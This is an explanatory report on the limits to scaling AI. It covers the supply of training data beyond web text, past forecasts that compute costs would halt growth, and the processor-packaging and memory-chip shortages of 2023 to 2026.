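The team started with YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or nearly a trillion seconds a year. They treated each second as one image, assumed ten years of uploads, and divided by YouTube's 7 per cent share of internet traffic to cover other sites. At 30 tokens a second, these inputs give about 4,050 trillion tokens. The published total is 1,350 trillion, which corresponds to 10 tokens a second.

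Later in 2024, in a longer study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI lowered the conversion rate to 22 tokens per image or second of video, because a newer encoder could describe an image in 32 tokens from a small vocabulary. At that rate, about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video would add roughly 400 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion tokens of text. This would less than double the available data, although Epoch AI writes in the study's summary that other media could plausibly triple it.

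If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, an extra 400 trillion tokens delays the crossing date by about eight months. Epoch AI called its conversion "an extremely rough guess" and gave a range of 2 to 290 tokens, which corresponds to a delay of one month to nearly three years.

### What a language model learns from video

A token-equivalent measures how compactly software can encode a picture, which may have little to do with how much a language model can learn from it. Much of the information in a video frame is detail such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and the next frame repeats most of it. Epoch AI noted that a high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes and a second of high-definition video only about 0.2. Speech is the part of a video most like text, and people speak at no more than four or five tokens a second.

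In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested whether video can stand in for text, on the premise that good text is nearly exhausted while visual data is practically endless. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted web text very slightly better than the first, but did slightly worse on a set of notes that was less like the training data. The video therefore contributed almost nothing to learning language, whereas another 520 billion tokens of text should have made the model clearly better.

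Other experiments give similar results. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), removing the visual content from the training data barely changed how well models predicted text or their average score on 15 language tests, although models trained on images did somewhat better at coding and common-sense reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, using models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, and found that images do some harm. By their fit, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens.

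Model size may explain some of this harm. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) reports that speech and text stopped competing with each other once a model had 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens of training data. Frontier models are larger than that, so training on other media may not harm them, but this doesn't mean that it improves their language skills.

Repeating data also helps less with images than with text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images gave 63 per cent of the benefit of a pass over fresh ones, and a third pass gave 23 per cent. They used mixture-of-experts models, which overfit repeated data faster than ordinary models do. They did not test long videos.

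Text helps models learn from images much more than images help them learn from text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data and between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Each increase in text improved the models' understanding of images. Tong and colleagues also found that adding general video improved a model's predictions of what a moving robot would see next more than doubling the number of robot recordings did. Developers therefore have good reason to buy video for models that interpret images or control robots, but it would not relieve a shortage of text.

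Transcribing speech in videos produces ordinary text. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos, averaging about ten minutes each. At three tokens a second, the transcripts would total about 26 trillion tokens if every video had continuous speech. Alibaba used more than that to train Qwen3. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos. At the same rate, that is about 11 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

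### Licences with publishers and forums

AI companies have paid for access to news archives and forums since 2023. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the forum Reddit about $60 million a year. Epoch AI lists agreements between OpenAI and Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* reports that OpenAI has about 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits.

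The table shows some of the larger or more recent deals. The sums come from The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* and BestMediaInfo's *Meta secures News Corp content in AI deal*. The details of the Washington Post agreement come from Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

| Parties | Date | Reported sum | Does it cover training? |
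|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | 2024 | over $250 million over five years | not specified in these reports |
| OpenAI and The Washington Post | April 2025 | not disclosed | not mentioned; covers summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT |
| Amazon and The New York Times | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | yes, and display in Amazon products |
| Meta and News Corp | March 2026 | up to $50 million a year for at least three years | yes, including archives |

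The newest deal is between Meta and Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue*. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* reports that the publisher's chief executive told staff about it shortly before he left in early November 2026. Neither company has confirmed it. Digiday adds that such deals are now valuable to news publishers mainly for letting AI systems look up articles while answering a question, rather than for training. Microsoft's marketplace for publishers' content, described in Digiday's *Media Briefing*, works similarly. Its first outside buyer, Yahoo, uses the articles in an AI search engine.

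These archives are small by the standards of pretraining. Agence France-Presse, which made a deal with the French developer Mistral in January 2025, produces 2,300 stories a day. If they average 500 words, that is about half a billion tokens a year, and the agency would need nearly two thousand years to write a trillion. Reddit has more text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at about 0.6 trillion tokens in total, although the posting rates they quote imply much less. Developers pay for accuracy, recent facts and protection from lawsuits, and they get very little extra text.

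Commissioned writing is even less likely to provide text in large volumes, since Villalobos and colleagues estimate that an amount comparable to Common Crawl would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Companies can therefore hire doctors, lawyers or programmers to write examples that teach models particular skills, but not to produce as much text as the web contains.

### Scanned books and the Anthropic settlement

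Books offer more text than newspapers do, and Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. It also bought printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and destroyed the originals, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use, meaning American law allows it without permission. He also accepted scanning purchased books. But he found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping pirated copies in a permanent library, and the company settled before a trial on damages that could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

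Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Scripps News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over books used to train Claude*. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some authors had objected that the payment was too small, but the judge called these complaints "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring, as quoted in The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

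Villalobos and colleagues measured one collection in which the average book was about 140,000 tokens. Seven million books of that length would contain about a trillion tokens, or fewer if the library held many duplicates. That is within Epoch AI's 2022 range for all digitised books, so one developer may already have held a large share of them.

Anthropic is paying $3,000 a book as compensation for piracy, which is not a market price. That comes to about two cents a token, and at that rate Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would cost some $330 billion. A printed copy usually costs less than $30, so under Alsup's ruling a developer can build a lawful library of books fairly cheaply.

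Other courts may disagree. Alsup's decision does not bind them, and because of the settlement no appeal court will review it. Some authors and publishers left the settlement to sue separately, and music publishers are seeking $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and other works. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the case has still not reached trial.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

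Some publishers sell access to their text, but many websites have tried to stop AI companies from taking theirs for free. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file listing which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may visit which pages. The file is only a request that crawlers can ignore.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They found that within a year new robots.txt restrictions had barred AI crawlers from about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, the collection of web pages that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28 per cent. When restrictions in websites' terms of service were counted, the share of the whole collection was 45 per cent.

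Such losses have little effect on when text runs out. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 5 per cent of the stock brings that date forward by three weeks, and losing 45 per cent by eight months. Developers also keep the copies they made before a site restricted access. The losses do more harm to the quality of the data, because the best-maintained sites restrict crawlers most, and to coverage of recent events, which are missing from old copies. Epoch AI similarly expected copyright to affect books and reputable news more than the total volume of text.

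Publishers have since moved from making requests to blocking crawlers. According to Media News' *Nieoficjalnie*, a Polish trade report from November 2026, the American publisher People Inc. admits 38 approved crawlers and blocks tens of thousands of others every day. Condé Nast also plans to block unapproved crawlers. About 300 media companies are pressing Congress to pass the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would ban AI agents from collecting web pages without identifying themselves.

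In mid-October 2026 Meta tried to get permission through its contracts, publishing terms that would have let it crawl the websites of businesses that use its advertising and other tools. It deleted the word "training" from the terms within days, but publishers still objected that they could refuse only by giving up the tools. Polish publishers complained to the competition authority, and on 5 November Meta suspended the change.

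### Private messages and company files

Most of what people write never reaches the public web, so personal and company data could be a further supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by dividing each platform's total by its share of web traffic. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. They estimated that messages on Meta's apps contain over 1,000 trillion tokens. That figure is probably too low, because they counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, while their own ratio of words to tokens gives about 7.

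They doubted that developers could use much of this text. Training on messages that people sent in confidence would be a grave breach of privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. The text is also poor training material, since the average post on Twitter (now X) is only about seven tokens long.

Their remaining objection was that competing companies own the data, so nobody could put all of it into one training run. This is true, but each owner can still use its own share. They estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens, nearly three times as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3, and that Twitter holds 17 trillion. Musk controls both Twitter and xAI. For Meta and xAI, the law and the quality of the text are better reasons for doubt than divided ownership.

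Fragmentation is a much stronger objection for company files, whose volume Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate. A developer would have to negotiate with thousands of firms, and each would risk teaching its methods to a model that its rivals also use. Villalobos and colleagues expected that even access to every private post and message would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

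None of these sources is known to have added nearly as much text as the web. Books have probably done the most for quality, but even a trillion tokens of them would be less than 3 per cent of Qwen3's training data. News and forum licences add reliable and recent material in smaller amounts. Video has broadened what models can do, and its transcripts could supply tens of trillions of tokens, but the one reported effort produced a tiny fraction of that. The figure of hundreds of trillions of tokens for private text is still only an estimate.

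## Forecasts from 2018 to 2024 that processors would become too costly or scarce

Most warnings that processors would hold back AI began with *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis better known as "AI and Compute". In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known models by counting operations where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that graphics processors ran at a third of their peak speed. The two methods gave answers within 10 per cent of each other for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

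Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Better chips explain part of this growth, but developers mostly used more chips, so costs rose nearly as fast as compute.

OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought the growth could last several more years. This was because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with existing technology.

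### How long budgets could last

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, doubted this and worked out when the money would run out. If compute rises tenfold every a years and the price of computation falls tenfold every b years, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every

1 / (1/a − 1/b) years

Compute was rising tenfold every 0.97 years, and Carey thought prices were falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Costs would then rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A company willing to spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up for 3.5 to 4.2 years. The American government could last for 4.5 to 5.5 years if it spent 1 per cent of national income, as it had on the atomic bomb. (Carey inverted one of the rates by mistake, so his published periods are a few months longer.)

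He added three to four years in case specialised hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, and concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. He said it could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, he argued, each unit had contributed less to progress than they had thought. Progress should therefore slow when the growth became unaffordable, and AI would be less capable by then than enthusiasts hoped. He allowed that there might be good reasons to treat AI differently from other fields with fast-rising research costs, but he wanted someone to state them.

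### The price of further gains

A falling error rate is worth paying for only up to a point. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to calculate the price of further improvement. They examined 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and three other tasks, and compared the models' error rates with the computation used to train them. They fitted the results with a power law:

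C₂/C₁ = (E₁/E₂)^α

The computation needed is proportional to (1/E)^α, where E is the error rate and α is a constant for each task. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, α was about 14. Cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take (11.5/5)¹⁴, or about 100,000, times as much computation. The team put the cost at $100 billion. Reaching an error of 1 per cent would cost 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the yearly output of the world economy.

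Thompson and his co-authors used these costs to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay them. They thought large gains were possible. In theory α could be as low as 4, which would make the first ImageNet step only 28 times as expensive as the existing model. They also estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

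The cost estimates are highly sensitive to the fitted curve, especially for tasks where α, the power law's exponent, is large. For object detection, where α was around 50, cutting the error from 46.7 to 30 per cent would take about 4 billion times as much computation. If α were 25, it would take about 64,000 times as much. An exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well as the power law and gave a cost a million times higher.

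The warning applied only if progress continued "along current lines", so the lack of a $100 billion image classifier does not refute it. But Thompson and colleagues also said that the limits would soon constrain a range of applications. Developers instead kept increasing compute for years, largely by training general language models, which the five benchmarks did not represent well.

### When a training run would cost more than the American economy

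Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave the most precise dates in *AI and Compute*. They asked what would happen if the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $450 million at Google's rental price for its own AI processors, assuming they ran at full speed.

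| The largest training run would cost as much as | Date |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The whole yearly output of the United States | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would delay the last date only slightly. The delay would be five months if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and eleven months if it doubled every two years.

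To check whether enough chips existed, Lohn and Musser then estimated that data centres received 35 million AI processors a year and kept each for three years. By the end of 2025, the trend would require a single model to use all of those processors for three years. They reached the figure of 35 million by assuming that data centres, which provided 37 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, also received 37 per cent of its chips, although data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. They admitted that the true number was probably much lower, but even a tenfold error in the supply would move the date by only a year.

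Lohn and Musser's remaining concern was communication between processors. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 processors, and its developers ran eight copies on different parts of the data. The processors constantly had to exchange results, and Lohn and Musser thought that these "traffic jams" were arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They set no date for this limit or for a limit on energy, which they discussed only in an endnote on emissions.

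They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly. They wrote that AI progress "will not grind to a halt", but expected it to depend more on better algorithms and on models designed for particular tasks.

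### How the trend ended while scaling continued

The 3.4-month doubling trend did end. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth since 2020 is less than half the old rate. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year.

| Growth in training compute | Per year | Over four years |
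|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 11.5x | 17,800x |
| Epoch AI's estimate since 2020 | 5x | 625x |
| Average implied by CNAS | 4.5x | 410x |

After four years, the old trend would have produced a training run 28 to 43 times larger than the slower rates would. Actual models are even further below the trend, because they had already fallen behind it by 2022. Lohn and Musser's trend line reaches about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2025, some 3,000 times the largest run that Epoch AI lists.

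Brockman's forecast failed badly. Five more years on the trend would have multiplied compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and Carey's for AlphaGo Zero. Some of the apparent slowdown may come from OpenAI's choice of models in 2018, since AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time. Later researchers used more models and found that compute doubled about every six months over the decade to 2022, which is fourfold growth a year.

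Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before anyone reached the spending limits in their calculations. GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest runs on its list, cost $490 million, about a fortieth of what Carey thought a private company might spend. Developers chose to raise spending per run more slowly than the trend required. Carey had allowed for this when he called his dates upper bounds.

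Lohn and Musser's estimates for particular models have been much more accurate than their trend line. They calculated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 used about half that much compute, and OpenAI put the cost at about $100 million. Lohn and Musser also described a run that would occupy 83,000 processors for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a government could afford. On their assumptions, it would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a private company has since completed a run of roughly that size.

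The need for processors to communicate with each other did not stop growth either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus had the capacity of 200,000 H100 processors by February 2025. The performance of leading systems grew about 2.6-fold a year through 2024, half from more chips and half from better ones, while hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. Dividing one rate by the other shows that the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every 2.3 years. That is near the faster end of the range Lohn and Musser considered, so their assumption about prices was reasonable.

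They wrongly expected progress to rely much less on added compute. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, repeated this expectation after GPT-4. He found that a bent line fitted the growth of compute far better than a straight one, and he thought companies seemed more reluctant to increase spending. He used OpenAI's results on programming problems to illustrate a possible reason. A model that cost $10 million to train would solve about 64 per cent of the problems, a $100 million model 74 per cent and a trillion-dollar model 91 per cent. Yet people had already reached 94 per cent by finding better ways to use GPT-4.

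Lohn was right about the bend, and he wrote that smaller gains might still justify the cost. Companies evidently decided that they did, and budgets kept rising long after forecasters saw signs of reluctance. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends as much every four months as the search for the Higgs boson cost. This money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so it does not show that any single training run cost billions.

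Some forecasters had changed their minds by 2024. CNAS (2024) projected that, within expected limits on cost and hardware, private companies could eventually train models with about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, a figure that includes gains from better algorithms.

Garfinkel's prediction about capabilities has also been less accurate than his prediction about compute. Growth in compute slowed, but GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 still improved about as much as the earlier trend implied.

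### The processor shortage of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 developers could not buy as many processors as they could afford, contrary to what the price forecasts had assumed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies rushed to order the H100 processor, which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

TSMC makes the processor from a disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines project patterns of light onto a coating on the wafer, and chemicals then remove or add material to form the circuits. After building many layers this way, TSMC tests the chips and cuts them apart. Each chip still needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, and the wiring on ordinary circuit boards is too coarse to carry data between them fast enough.

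Advanced packaging solves this by placing the processor and the memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The manufacturer then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a base that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". An interposer has to hold both the processor and the memory, so fewer interposers than processors fit on a wafer.

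Before 2023 few products needed CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, so the company had little spare equipment for it. TSMC could print AI processors on production lines that also served other customers, but it could not package them on those lines. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes packaging and high-bandwidth memory as tighter limits than wafer production. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage on CoWoS capacity rather than on the chips themselves.

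TSMC expected the shortage to be brief. In July 2023 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that packaging supply would probably become less tight towards the end of 2024. Liu said in September that TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in about a year and a half. In February 2024 Nvidia reported that H100 supply was improving, but it expected demand for its next generation of chips to exceed supply. Large buyers also planned to get many more processors. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

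In July 2024 Wei gave a later date, saying he expected supply to stay very tight, probably through 2025, and hoped for relief in 2026. TSMC had meanwhile been roughly doubling its packaging capacity each year. Such forecasts are difficult because demand is growing as well as capacity. If a factory can meet 80 per cent of demand and then doubles its output, it can meet 160 per cent of the original demand, so the shortage ends only if demand has grown by no more than 60 per cent.

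The supply of AI processors grew very fast even while buyers were complaining. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The largest AI data centre had computing capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

Individual developers could increase their computing power faster than total supply grew by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Even in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

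The shortage made developers wait and may have delayed some training runs, since buyers would probably have bought more processors if TSMC could have packaged them. But OpenAI's fourfold growth is close to the long-run growth of training compute, so any slowdown was too small to show clearly in the trend.

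## The memory chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

Shortages of two parts, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), limited the production of AI processors in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of each that year, measured by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. These companies could get more processor capacity by outbidding phone and laptop companies. But they already had nearly all the HBM, so memory makers could supply more only by expanding or by switching production away from ordinary memory, and the switching spread the shortage to everyone who buys memory.

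### What memory does in an AI processor

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can work on them. To produce one token with an ordinary language model, it has to read all of the model's parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, slightly too much to fit in the memory of ten H100 processors. Each H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so sixteen of them would need 15 milliseconds to read the whole model. At the speed Meta achieved in training, the arithmetic for one token would take them little more than 0.1 milliseconds.

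Companies reduce this waste by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But the system must also store intermediate results for each user's conversation, which takes more memory. Epoch AI describes memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, as a frequent limit on running AI models.

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Manufacturers make DRAM chips on a silicon wafer, cut thousands of holes through them and fill the holes with metal. They grind the chips thinner than a hair, stack eight to sixteen of them on a base chip and bond the layers together. Data travels up and down the stack through more than a thousand connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module.

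The holes and connections take up space that could have stored data, and stacking ruins some good chips. If each layer works with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability yⁿ. In a 12-layer stack, 11 per cent of stacks fail if each layer has a 99 per cent success rate, and more than 21 per cent fail if the rate is 98 per cent.

HBM therefore requires significantly more wafers for the same amount of memory, as the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce explains in *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). If it takes three times as many, a factory that switches a tenth of its wafers to HBM loses 10 per cent of its ordinary output and gains HBM equal to only 3.3 per cent of its original output. Its total production of bits falls by almost 7 per cent, even though it is still running at full capacity.

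New factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI. Engineers then have to adjust the process until enough of the chips work, and each wafer spends months in production. TrendForce expected plants opening in 2027 to produce little before the second half of that year and to make a substantial difference only in 2028.

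### From glut to shortage

Memory makers had too much stock in early 2023, when inventories reached 31 weeks, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. The market returned to normal by 2024. In May 2025 the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, began to climb steeply.

Contract prices, which large customers negotiate in advance, then rose too. TrendForce put the rise for conventional DRAM at 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce first forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 per cent, then raised its forecast to 90 to 95 per cent. If the later forecast was right, prices nearly tripled in six months. Prices also rose for flash memory, which stores files when the power is off.

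The price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). The increases were slowing by then, and TrendForce forecast a rise of 10 to 15 per cent for the fourth quarter.

Large buyers responded by reserving supply years ahead. Micron, the largest American memory maker, had committed more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output by the end of September (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Much of this was under "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige customers to pay even if they no longer want the chips.

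SK hynix, the South Korean company that makes about half the world's HBM, went further in October and called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to the company's full statement in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, that claim included orders still under discussion. Signed long-term contracts covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

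Smaller buyers had less protection. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said suppliers were not delivering enough even under the company's contracts. Team Group was paying 30 to 50 per cent above contract prices on the spot market to make up the difference.

Phone and computer companies raised prices, put less memory in their products or sold fewer of them. Herbst cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7 per cent in 2026, and Swain cites another that the average price of a PC would rise 17 per cent. Jacobs writes in *Micron CEO expects memory shortages to stretch beyond 2027* that Micron decided in late 2025 to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

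### How long forecasters expect it to last

Most forecasters expect new factories to add significant supply from 2028, but they disagree about whether this will end the shortage. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), written for the research firm Gartner, forecasts tight DRAM supply through 2030. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026), written for Counterpoint, another research firm, gives 2028 as the likely turning point. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects relief sooner, according to *Sigmaintell* (Chiang, 2026). *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) cites an estimate by the newspaper Nikkei Asia that HBM supply will fall far short of demand.

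| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK hynix | 2026 | Shortage lasts through 2030 | Maruccia |
| Analysts cited by Nikkei Asia | 2026 | Supply meets about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027 | Maruccia |
| Micron | mid-2026 | Tight beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028 | Jacobs |
| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Gap narrows significantly in 2027; possible pullback in 2029 | Chiang |
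| Micron | about 1 October 2026 | 2027 and 2028 "much tighter" than 2026 | Swain |
| Gerry Chen, Team Group | 2 November 2026 | Worst until mid-2027; balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Herbst |

Micron has more than once extended its forecast of how long memory supply will stay tight. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* quotes an earlier warning from Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, that supply would stay tight beyond 2026. By mid-2026 the forecast was "beyond 2027", and a few months later he expected 2028 to be tighter than 2026. He has never given an end date, and says he cannot see when supply and demand will balance.

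The 60 per cent estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures reported alongside it. Maruccia writes that output would have to grow about 12 per cent a year for two years to close the gap, and that Counterpoint projected 7.5 per cent. After two years at the slower rate, output would be about 92 per cent of what buyers needed:

(1.075/1.12)² ≈ 0.92

The growth rates may refer to all DRAM and the 60 per cent only to HBM. TrendForce puts the shortfall for all DRAM at 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. A shortfall that small can accompany a fivefold price rise if buyers find it hard to do without memory. The size of the shortfall also depends on which buyers the analyst counts. A phone company that cancels a model because memory costs too much no longer adds to demand, although it would have bought the memory at last year's price.

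The companies forecasting the longest shortages also profit from them. SK hynix (2026) reported a third-quarter operating profit of 80 per cent of revenue and, in the same announcement, predicted a shortage through 2030. Its shares rose 10.9 per cent that day. Team Group earned record revenue. The forecasts also help sellers in negotiations, because a customer who expects scarcity until 2030 has good reason to sign a five-year contract at today's high prices.

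The makers may still be right. They know their customers' orders and their own construction schedules better than outsiders do, and Gartner, which doesn't sell memory, also forecast DRAM scarcity through 2030. But orders are a poor guide to demand five years ahead, especially if nervous customers order more than they need. CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by buyers ranging from street traders to major manufacturers.

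### Fewer data centres or fewer phones?

AI companies have mostly obtained more memory by outbidding other buyers. The growth in shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI processors, is the clearest sign that they were still getting enough to expand quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, the chip company that supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. The average chip was also about a fifth more powerful, so the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

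Broadcom does not publish a count, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from a model of TPU production costs and an assumed profit margin. If Broadcom raised its prices to cover expensive memory and the model missed part of the increase, the estimate would be too high. Google may also have obtained HBM that another chip designer wanted. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Google did not gain only by taking supply from its rivals.

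Events in China also suggest that the supply of AI processors was a tighter limit there than memory. Late in 2026, Chinese cloud companies cut some of their DRAM orders for 2027, according to TrendForce research cited in the Taiwanese news report *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩* (UDN). North American companies immediately took up the supply. The Chinese companies also ordered less flash storage because they couldn't get enough AI processors to use with it.

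Even so, the shortage probably kept AI companies from building as much as they wanted. According to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), SK hynix says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver. Some of that demand may be duplicate orders, but HBM was already scarce in 2025, when processor production had spare capacity. Swain reports that cloud companies have also economised since the first half of 2026 by replacing 96- and 128-gigabyte memory modules in some servers with 32- and 64-gigabyte ones.

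High memory prices may slow construction more than physical scarcity. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, before the steepest price rises. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rose 50 per cent.

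On those figures, for every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else. They would have about 9 per cent less for processors, buildings and power equipment, despite a record budget.

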